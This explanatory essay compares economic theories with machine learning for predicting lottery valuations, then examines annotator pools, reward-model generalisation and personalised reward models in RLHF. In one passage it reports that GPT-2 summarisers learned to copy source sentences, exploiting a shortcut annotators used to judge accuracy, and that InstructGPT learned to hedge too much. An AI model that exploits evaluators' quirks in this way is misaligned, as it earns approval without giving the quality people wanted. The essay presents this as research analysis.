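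The 86% guarantee depends on the groups being interchangeable, which is doubtful when 30 of them come from one study. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as a single group, and the machine-learning methods again transferred worse. They also gave some of the 44 test groups more weight than others, to represent a new group drawn from a different population. The 95th percentile of normalised error was no higher for prospect theory than for the forest, whatever weights they used.

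### New lotteries and new people

An obvious explanation is that the flexible methods overfitted to the people they were trained on. If one group liked prizes containing the digit 8, a forest could learn this preference and wrongly apply it to the next group. Prospect theory could not fit such a preference because it has no parameter for digits.

The 30-country study allowed a direct check of whether the failures came from learning the quirks of one country's subjects, because subjects in 29 of the countries priced the same 28 lotteries and those in the remaining country priced 24 of them. When Andrews and colleagues used only these 30 groups, the intervals for transfer error were practically the same for all methods. The normalised errors differed slightly, but every interval stayed below about 1.3. The forest did not fail here, which suggests that those quirks did not cause the failures.

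The researchers then combined the subjects from all 30 countries and treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as a separate group, so that a method trained on answers about one lottery had to predict answers about another. The economic theories had a larger advantage here than in the main analysis. A forest trained on a single lottery is at an extreme disadvantage because it can only predict the same number for every lottery, but the theories still did better when both were trained on three or five lotteries.

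An example adapted from the paper shows why. A group values the coin toss for $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility fits this exactly with an α of about 0.58, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If a second group values the same toss at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. If a third group values a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise at $11, expected utility predicts $10.87. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery always pays at least $10.

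The methods did about equally well on held-out people who faced familiar tasks, but the theories did better on held-out tasks. The within-group test could not show this difference because nearly every lottery in the test data also appeared in the training data. The main analysis mixed the two situations. In 870 of its 1,892 pairs, the two groups came from different countries in the 30-country study, where the lotteries were almost identical. This helps explain why all the intervals start near 1.

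The remaining pairs also varied in difficulty. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied, so a forest trained on one of these groups has no data on how answers change with the prizes. In the 129 pairs that used one of these groups for training, the forest's error was on average 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times in the other pairs. Andrews and colleagues could predict much of the variation in this ratio from the lotteries alone, without using the subjects' answers.

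A team that plans to use a flexible method therefore has reason to vary its questions as well as recruit more people. A theory reduces the need for varied questions because it specifies how answers to different lotteries are related.

People in the 30 countries may still have had different attitudes to risk. Suppose subjects typically differ from their country's average by $4, and the averages of two countries differ by $1.50. A model trained in one country then has a typical error of √(4² + 1.5²) = $4.27 in the other, only 7% more than a model trained there. The $1.50 difference adds little to the error in predicting individual answers, but it could matter a great deal when forecasting the country's average. Normalised transfer error would barely reflect it.

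### More training groups and better tuning

Researchers often have data from more than one group. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups at a time and tested on the other 41, the forest's interval for transfer error narrowed considerably, and the theories' advantage shrank but did not disappear. Three groups usually cover more kinds of lottery than one, so a new lottery is more likely to resemble one in the training data.

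The way the researchers tuned the flexible methods may also have contributed. A random forest has settings that control its complexity, such as the maximum depth of its trees. Researchers usually choose these settings on held-out data, just as they choose the strength of a penalty. The researchers could hold out a whole group when they had three for training, but only some of the group's answers when they had one. Tuning on those answers made transfer worse than keeping the default settings, so they used the defaults in the main analysis.

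Tuning a model on held-out answers about lotteries that were in its training data favours settings that reproduce the details of those lotteries, and these settings may be wrong for new lotteries. Regularisation helps with transfer only if its strength is chosen on data that differ from the training data in the same way as the data the model will eventually be applied to.

### How much a theory rules out

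A model with few parameters can still be very flexible, so prospect theory's having only four may not explain why it avoids overfitting and transfers well. Economists have therefore developed ways to measure flexibility directly.

They start from a measure of fit. Subjects disagree about what a lottery is worth, so a large prediction error may reflect a bad theory or merely a disagreement that no theory could predict from the lottery alone. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two with

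completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as predicting that everyone values a lottery at its average payout. A lookup table provides an estimate of the lowest possible error. It records the average answer to each lottery in the training data and predicts that same answer for the test data. This works only when many people have priced each lottery.

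Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, applied the measure to 25 lotteries without losses. The average squared error was 98.32 for the naive rule, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the lookup table. Prospect theory is 95% complete because it reduced the naive rule's error by 34.57, compared with 36.45 for the lookup table.

A theory flexible enough to fit any answers would also score close to 100%. To find out how far this explains the result, the researchers generated 100 random sets of answers to the 25 lotteries, requiring only that each certainty equivalent lie between the two prizes and that a plainly better lottery not be worth less than a worse one. They fitted the theory to each set and divided its error by that of the naive rule. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 for a theory that fits every set perfectly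 and 1 for one that fits them no better than the naive rule.

| Theory | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | α | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Probability weighting only | γ, δ | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory for gains | α, γ, δ | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Prospect theory was 71% complete even for invented answers, so its 95% for real ones is weaker evidence than it appears. Dropping the curve for money lowers completeness by only four percentage points and makes the theory much more restrictive, which suggests that the weighting of probabilities accounts for most of the theory's accuracy. The restrictiveness score depends on how one invents the answers and on which lotteries one uses. Slightly different random distributions gave prospect theory scores between 0.17 and 0.41, and the score rose to 0.50 for lotteries with three possible prizes.

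These results make it harder to attribute prospect theory's success in the 44-group study to a lack of flexibility, as Andrews and colleagues also point out. On a fixed list of two-prize lotteries, the theory can reproduce most plausible patterns of answers. But fitting its parameters to answers about some lotteries determines its predictions for all others. A lookup table, which has a restrictiveness of 0, makes no prediction for a lottery it does not contain. Transfer depends on how strongly answers about some lotteries constrain predictions about others, which restrictiveness on a fixed list does not measure directly.

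We don't yet know how widely this result applies. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites a study of cash-transfer programmes in which economic models also gave better recommendations for new settings, but she calls for more evidence. She also lists problems, including choices between two lotteries, where existing theories miss much of what machine learning can predict even within one dataset.

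### Adding theory to a flexible method

Researchers have combined theory with machine learning to make predictions of choices between lotteries that are both accurate and stable. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on an open contest to predict how often people would choose each of two lotteries. Entrants could train their models on 210 problems, and the organisers tested the models on 60 new ones.

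The winning entry, out of 20, used a machine-learning method whose inputs included the predictions of a psychological theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). BEAST assumes that people compare the average payouts of the two lotteries and also imagine a few possible outcomes. Some of this imagining is biased, for example towards the worst outcome or towards treating all outcomes as equally likely. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th.

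The contest also scored each model by the number of people one would have to observe on a new problem before their average predicted the next person better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7 and the entry without theory scored 15.2. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second with 22.7, so most of the winner's accuracy came from the theory. Fourteen entries did not differ significantly from the winner, so the exact ranking means little, but the entry without theory was significantly worse.

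The choice of theory made a large difference. For problems where subjects had no feedback on earlier choices, BEAST predicted about as well as observing 15 people would, and a version of prospect theory with random errors about as well as observing 7. Using the theories' predictions as inputs to a random forest raised these figures only to 17 and 8. Prospect theory's 95% completeness in predicting certainty equivalents therefore did not carry over to this related task.

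Another way to use a theory is to train a network on its predictions first. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, generated about 100,000 pairs of lotteries that no subject had seen and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then trained it further on a small set of real choices, adjusting its weights in very small steps.

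The first stage acts as a prior that keeps the network close to the theory where the real data are uninformative. Xu and colleagues learned a similar starting point from related robot tasks, but their data came from other demonstrators rather than from a theory.

An earlier contest's data had fewer than 100 problems for training. On these data, an ordinary network's predictions of the share of people choosing an option were off by about 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST alone and 7 for the pre-trained network. (These figures are square roots of the average squared errors in the paper.) The machine-learning methods that had only the raw descriptions of the lotteries all did far worse than BEAST.

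Bourgin and colleagues then collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems to see whether pre-training would still help with more data. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the typical error was 13 points with pre-training and 20 points without. The advantage shrank steadily as they added data, and with the full training set both networks had a typical error of 9.7 points. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the choices of only about 16 participants per problem are a noisy measure of what the population would choose.

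These tests held out problems and predicted averages over people. The new problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so they differed less from what the model had been trained on than many of the lotteries in the 44-group study did. Andrews and colleagues left combinations of theory and machine learning to future work, so their results do not show whether a pre-trained network would keep its accuracy in a group that faced very different lotteries. It would probably do better there than an ordinary network if the invented data covered those lotteries, because the theory would then supply a default where there are no human data.

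Later work has used the same method for other data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried it on choices between lotteries described in words, using 20,000 choices labelled by BEAST. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on prices simulated from an economic model of financial options, then on market prices. This network clearly outperformed both the economic model and a network trained only on market data. The gains were especially large when samples were small, when markets were unstable, and when the economic model was not far wrong. Training on a few real observations can correct only some of a theory's errors, so a badly mistaken theory is a poor starting point.

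## A reward model trained on about forty annotators

Andrews and colleagues could test each fitted model on 43 groups of people whose data had not been used to fit it. OpenAI had one group of about 40 people when it trained InstructGPT, an early-2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how those people's judgements shaped the model and reports two tests of whether it also suited others.

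The annotators were contractors from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% on both. This favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. OpenAI also graded candidates' answers to sensitive requests and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

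The contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to train its GPT-3 model to follow instructions. They also ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 requests, most of them from customers. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

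### Many comparisons from one ranking

Each ranking covered between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model's loss on one request x is

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over the pairs, y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ turns the difference in reward into the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. If the preferred response scores 1 higher, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum; if it scores 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every request the same weight, however many responses it had.

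When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was updated on the same text up to eight times per pass. The researchers then kept all the pairs from one request together, so that the model scored each response once and was updated once per ranking. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on validation data.

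Treating the pairs as independent would be a mistake, like treating 10,000 survey answers from ten people as independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C, so 36 pairs from one ranking are not 36 separate judgements. Pairs from different rankings by the same annotator are also related because they reflect the same tastes, and batching by request doesn't remove that relationship. The data contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties, but they came from about 40 people.

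### Two tests on new annotators

To measure overfitting to the annotators used in training, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the annotators they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by the held-out annotators. (An appendix gives these figures with the labels apparently swapped.) Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for held-out annotators.

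This drop of 2.8 percentage points is much smaller than the 12 to 23 points that Geva and colleagues found for people who wrote test questions. The InstructGPT annotators judged texts written by a model, and personal habits probably affect judging less than they affect writing.

Two training annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so the reward model predicted a new annotator's choice almost as well as another annotator's answer would have. The highest accuracy a model could reach may be above 72.6%, depending on how the disagreement was spread across comparisons. If 84% of annotators favoured the same response in every comparison, two of them would agree 73% of the time, and a model that always picked the popular response would be right 84% of the time. If annotators were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be about 73%. The reward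 model may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

For the other test, OpenAI hired new contractors from the same vendors. They contributed no training data and took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training annotators, who chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time. The new contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened annotators did. Screening may have made little difference to agreement, or the new contractors may have had easier comparisons.

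Some of the comparisons with GPT-3 were probably very easy. In one hand-picked example, a user asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more suggestions for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. People with very different tastes would agree that the story is better, so their agreement is little evidence of how they would choose between two competent answers.

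Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers". The evidence supports this for people hired through the same vendors to do the same job. In the five-group test, even the held-out annotators had passed the screening and worked under the same researchers. Neither test included a sample of the public or of OpenAI's customers. The researchers call the test with new contractors preliminary and want tests on broader groups and on requests where people disagree.

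The small drop in accuracy also does not show that the annotators wanted the same things. The reward model gives each response a single score, whoever is judging it. If half the annotators liked long answers and half liked short ones, the model would predict both groups' choices badly, and it would do equally badly on new annotators who were split the same way.

### Whose preferences the model learned

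Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a specific group of people, not to human values in general. The annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree.

The researchers count themselves among the people the model represents, because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases. They told annotators to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore have ranked the same two responses differently at different stages.

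OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since they wrote most of the requests. These customers came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, which biased the list towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that annotators, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. They kept the team of annotators small so they could work closely with it.

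Whether such a team is a problem depends on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles. If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, a team that thinks like the designers is desirable, and OpenAI's screening makes sense. If they provide evidence that the designers lack, the team should include people who have it. If they have authority to decide how the model should behave, representation is a matter of fairness.

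### Habits that all annotators share

Three years earlier, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had trained the language model GPT-2 on choices by Scale AI's annotators and then asked Scale's annotators to judge the results. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called this "perilous". Good ratings show that the model has learned to please the annotators, but not that their judgements capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirks in how the annotators work.

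Their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries even to reference summaries that people had written, though not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate. When choosing the best of four summaries of online posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the annotators only 46% of the time. (Guessing would give 25%.)

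Testing on new annotators might not reveal such a problem, because if they are equally short of time, they may use the same shortcut and prefer the same copied sentences. InstructGPT had a similar fault. It sometimes hedged too much when a question had a fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. New annotators with the same instructions would probably have rewarded the hedging too.

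More data of this kind cannot solve the problem, because preference data determine annotators' biases only up to a common offset, as *BA-DPO* (2026) explains. Comparing annotators can reveal that one of them likes long answers more than the others do. But if they all overrate long answers by the same amount, the data can't distinguish that bias from quality, so someone has to decide in advance which features of an answer count as quality and which as bias.

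### Why pooled answers hide disagreement

To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one annotator. A dataset like this shows which response the annotator chose but not whether other people would have chosen differently. If it also leaves out who judged each comparison, collecting more of the same data does not help.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people. One type chooses response A over B with probability 2/3 + t, and the other with probability 2/3 − t. In the pooled data A wins two-thirds of the time, whatever t is. If t is 0, everyone mildly prefers A. If t is 0.3, half of the people choose A 97% of the time, and the other half prefer B and choose A only 37% of the time. Under the logit rule, the average difference in reward between A and B is 0.69 when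 t is 0 and 1.41 when t is 0.3.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of people's preferences from such anonymous data. An M-estimator returns the answer with the lowest total loss over the data points, as most practical learning methods do. An estimate is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the data grow. With one anonymous choice per data point, the expected loss depends only on how often each response wins in the whole population, so the two populations above give the same estimate although their variances differ. Further assumptions about the types might make a consistent estimate possible, but the estimate would then depend on those assumptions.

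As in the rail example, two linked answers from each person distinguish the two populations. A randomly chosen person picks A both times with probability 0.44 if t is 0 and 0.53 if t is 0.3. Subtracting the square of the pooled rate, (2/3)² = 0.44, gives the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is 0 in the first population and 0.09 in the second. The researchers need no other information about the person, but the second answer must be a fresh judgement, because someone who repeats a remembered answer will look more decided than they are.

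A single model can learn the average reward directly if every type of person labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH data, which they relabelled with three simulated types of people who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model trained on anonymous labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%, but collecting such labels from real people would cost far more.

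### Experts and crowd workers judging the same responses

Few datasets have several identified people judging the same responses. For example, PRISM has many annotators, but no two of them rated the same conversation. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found two datasets that allow a comparison between groups of annotators. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged some of the same responses from six other models.

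The two experts on a MultiPref pair disagreed half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On 246 similar cases in MT-Bench, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

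Much of the 9.2% could be ordinary disagreement between individuals, rather than a difference in what experts and crowd workers want. Suppose that 80% of all annotators, expert or not, would choose the same response. If we draw two pairs of annotators at random and each pair is unanimous, the pairs will still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Whichever explanation is right, the label on a particular comparison depends heavily on who judged it.

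In both datasets, the six models nevertheless ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels. A model's rank depends on its average over many comparisons, where individual disagreements tend to cancel out. In MultiPref, switching groups moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The leading gap was 11.1 points, too large for such a shift to close. But two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that they had a 38% chance of trading places.

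Longer rankings have smaller gaps between models. Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates and calculated the probability that changing the annotators would move at least one model in the ranking.

| Models ranked | Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% |

Jha trusts these figures partly because resampling the real comparisons also moved at least one of the six models 28% of the time. But the real gaps between the models are uneven, and the same formula gives about 60% when applied to them, so the match is partly a coincidence and the exact chances are uncertain. Still, crowding more models into the same range clearly makes swaps more likely. Many of these swaps would be between nearly equal models, which matters little unless someone cares about the exact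 order.

A reward model learns from individual labels, so changing the annotators could affect it even if the ranking stays stable. Jha suspects that it would, but did not train a reward model to test this. The study did test three language models as judges in place of human annotators, and they agreed with the crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. Developers who report how often such a judge agrees with humans therefore need to specify which group of people they compared it with.

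### Who annotates now, and whether it matters

Developers have become less open about their annotators since InstructGPT. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documentation of six families of language models. OpenAI published no further details about its annotators for GPT-4 or its later models. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its early annotators were all based in the United States and that 68% were white. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it said only that it worked with companies that manage data workers. Academic papers often omit such details too, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025.

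*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. A large pool is not necessarily representative either. In one project, more than 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages, but half of the contributions were in English. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends borrowing from survey research by defining the population first, recruiting to quotas, and keeping each annotator's labels separate so that researchers can reweight them later.

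The evidence on whether annotators' backgrounds matter is mixed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, choose between actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. The demographic groups it recorded chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. But groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios, and the study provides little evidence about people elsewhere.

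*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that, on controversial topics, reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models to favour a group's views did not solve the problem. Adding annotators from a poorly matched group may not solve it either. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, language models' judgements stayed far from those of the largest group of annotators, which had 169 members. The study suggests that the mismatch may come from the models' pretraining text, in which case later annotator data could correct only part of it.

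Adding annotators can make a single reward model less useful. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on people's choices between recordings of movement, raising the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Robots trained with a single reward model performed worse as the number of annotators grew. This may be because a hundred people judge movement by more varied standards than ten do, and a single model has to average those standards. The study scored the robots on the benchmark's own measure of performance, not on how well the reward model predicted new annotators, so the result is consistent with the advantage of asking more people when estimating a population average.

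Yuan and colleagues' alternative combines four reward components. It did about as well as the best single model with ten annotators and better with a hundred, averaging 84.3 against 77.4 over six walking and running tasks. Its performance hardly changed as annotators were added. However, the weights on the components depend on the recording rather than on the person judging it, so the model still gives a recording the same reward whoever judges it.

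## Fitting a reward model to a new person from a few comparisons

One model could represent people who want different things if the weights on Yuan and colleagues' reward components depended on the person instead of the recording. Researchers learn such components, called basis rewards, from many people's comparisons, so they only have to estimate the weights from a new person's few comparisons.

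### Basis rewards and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted this idea from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each viewer, a column for each film, and a number in each cell for how much that viewer likes that film. Most cells are empty. But if a few patterns of taste, mixed in different proportions, can reproduce every row, a handful of ratings may be enough to place a new viewer. Mathematicians say that such a table has low rank. A language model has far too many possible responses to give each one a column, so LoRe calculates the basis rewards from the text:

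r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y), where R(x, y) = A · e(x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the response, and e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent them. The matrix A turns this list into a few basis rewards, R. Person u's weights, w_u, are non-negative and add up to 1.

Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for brevity and one for warmth. One response scores 2 and 0 on them, and another scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the responses rewards of 1.6 and 0.2, and chooses the first with probability 0.80. Someone with the weights reversed gives them 0.4 and 0.8, and chooses the first with probability 0.40. (Real basis rewards come without names, and may not match any trait that people have a word for.)

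LoRe applies the Bradley–Terry loss used for InstructGPT's reward model to each person's own reward, and averages it over that person's comparisons. Training adjusts A and everyone's weights to minimise the sum of these averages. For a newcomer, the method keeps A fixed and fits only w_u. With five basis rewards, that means fitting five weights instead of the 4,096 that a separate reward would need. Unlike partial pooling, this procedure does not pull a newcomer's weights towards the average person's.

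### Two datasets that record who chose what

Fitting personal weights requires data that link each choice to a person. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations that about 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. The median participant made 19 comparisons over six conversations, many of them about values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per annotator. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see directly where people disagree.

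Zhang and colleagues built the dataset because they suspected that existing ones hide disagreement. When writing to a chatbot about a bereavement, some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith and others a secular one. Comparing two secular answers does not show which kind a person prefers. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 15,000 people responses written to express different values, and found that preferences varied widely within each of the five countries. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

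The researchers then tested whether models could learn particular values from PRISM's responses. They had GPT-4o relabel the comparisons as if it always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer. Even with consistent labels, the trained models expressed the chosen value only slightly more than before. Training worked much better when the candidate responses had been written together by a model instructed to represent diverse values. The trained models then beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. Community Alignment uses such candidates, so it should reveal personal differences that PRISM's comparisons may miss.

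### A formatting fault

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of new people's choices on PRISM after about four comparisons from each person. A single reward model for everybody predicted 61.0%.

These figures are now in doubt. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred response from this punctuation alone. The test data had the same fault, so testing on held-out choices or people could not reveal it. The cue works equally well whatever a person's tastes, which would be consistent with LoRe scoring 71.0% both on the people it was trained on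 and on new ones.

Eldagla and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 98% with the released code. When they formatted both responses in the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that LoRe was meant to improve. Citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, they report that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies. The published 71.0% is far from 98%, so it is unclear how much of it the fault explains.

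### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It splits each person's weights into a population part, w̄, and a personal deviation, δ_u:

r_u(x, y) = (w̄ + δ_u) · R(x, y)

Weights can be negative, so one person can like what another dislikes. Fitting adds the penalty

λ₁ · ‖Aᵀw̄‖² + λ₂ · (average over people of ‖Aᵀδ_u‖²)

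to the loss. The first term keeps the population's reward small and the second keeps each person's reward close to it, much as IRLEED penalises demonstrators' deviations from their shared reward. The researchers chose both strengths on validation data. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a population-only model, so the difference in accuracy shows what the personal part contributes.

A comparison of RBD with LoRe used corrected data from 200 English-speaking annotators in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs of responses per person. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of held-out choices by the same people. RBD predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. The existing reward model, which had not been trained on these people's choices, predicted 64% of the held-out ones. LoRe had therefore overfitted so badly that training on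 people's choices made its predictions of their held-out choices worse.

The loss came mostly from LoRe's extra basis rewards. With a single basis reward, LoRe's weights must all equal 1, so it is a population-only model without a penalty. In this form it scored 0.4 percentage points below the existing reward model, but with five or more basis rewards it scored 3.2 points below. RBD scored about three points above the existing model regardless of the number of basis rewards, because its penalties limited the rewards even when there were many.

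However, RBD's improvement did not come from personalisation. Removing every personal deviation changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. It also held at every strength of the personal penalty from 0 to 16, which suggests that the penalty was not suppressing a useful signal. (Training still stopped once the fit to validation data levelled off, and this too would have limited the deviations.)

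The researchers then fitted the population part and the basis rewards to 140 people and tried to adapt the model to the other 60. The table shows accuracy on those 60 people's held-out choices, averaged over three runs, with the spread between runs.

| Comparisons from each new person | Population part only (%) | With personal part (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
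| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to a person never helped. The drop after five comparisons is no larger than the spread between runs, so it is only weak evidence of harm, but so few comparisons can easily misrepresent a person's preferences. Suppose a person prefers short answers by a reward of 1, so they choose the shorter answer with probability 0.73. One in eight such people would choose the longer answer in at least three of five comparisons. Partial pooling would give so few comparisons little weight, so a heavier penalty for people who have made fewer comparisons would probably have reduced the loss.

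The population part beat the existing reward model by about three points, both for the new people and for those it was fitted to. In another test, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into halves and fitted a population reward to each. The first half's reward predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own reward.

A population reward fitted to PRISM did not transfer to another dataset, Community Alignment. It predicted 59.8% of choices there, compared with 63.6% for the existing reward model, although it had beaten that model by four points on PRISM. The two datasets differ in their people, their prompts and how the responses were produced, so it is unclear from this test which difference caused the failure. The study of 44 groups suggests that the material being judged can matter as much as the people judging it.

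### What the missing personal signal could mean

A method may find no personal preferences because there are none or because it cannot detect them. To check the second possibility, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people, each of whom liked some features of a response and disliked others, and had them all judge the same pool of responses. In 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of them chose differently. In one test, a single reward for everybody predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each person's own fitted reward predicted 91%. Over four runs, people's own rewards predicted their choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than rewards fitted to someone else. On the real data, the difference was about zero.

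In this experiment, RBD was right 89% of the time with one basis reward and LoRe 51%, because RBD can represent a person who dislikes what the basis reward measures by giving it a negative weight. LoRe needed a second basis reward, opposite to the first, to reach 89%.

The other control kept PRISM's real responses and its roughly 15 pairs per person. The researchers divided people into two groups and altered the numerical representations of the responses so that the groups had opposite preferences. Accuracy was 54% with no added preference and 83% when the added preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to detect a strong preference shared by half the population.

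Eldagla and colleagues concede that the controls do not rule out personal preferences that are weaker or take a different form. Even in the artificial data, where the simulated people never contradicted themselves, the method matched only about half of them to their own preferences. Real people do contradict themselves, which could hide real differences in their tastes.

Both controls also planted preferences that the reward model's 4,096 numbers could express. If real people disagree about something those numbers leave out, no set of weights can recover it. Such disagreement is plausible because the numbers come from a model trained to give each response the same score for everybody. Barreto and colleagues found signs of this problem with simulated people. When they trained a reward model without distinguishing between people, refitting only its last layer to each newcomer did not improve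 it. Personalisation worked when the model had learned its features from data that identified each person.

Accuracy can also miss real differences. Suppose that in every comparison people choose the more popular response with an average probability of 0.67, and that each person's own probability typically differs from this by 0.1. Few people would then prefer the less popular response, so even perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. If people typically differed by 0.2, the gain would be about 4 points. It would also be larger on comparisons that divide people evenly. The null result is therefore evidence against large, stable differences that a model could learn from these data, but many people could still have mild preferences of their own.

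### Large gains with simulated people

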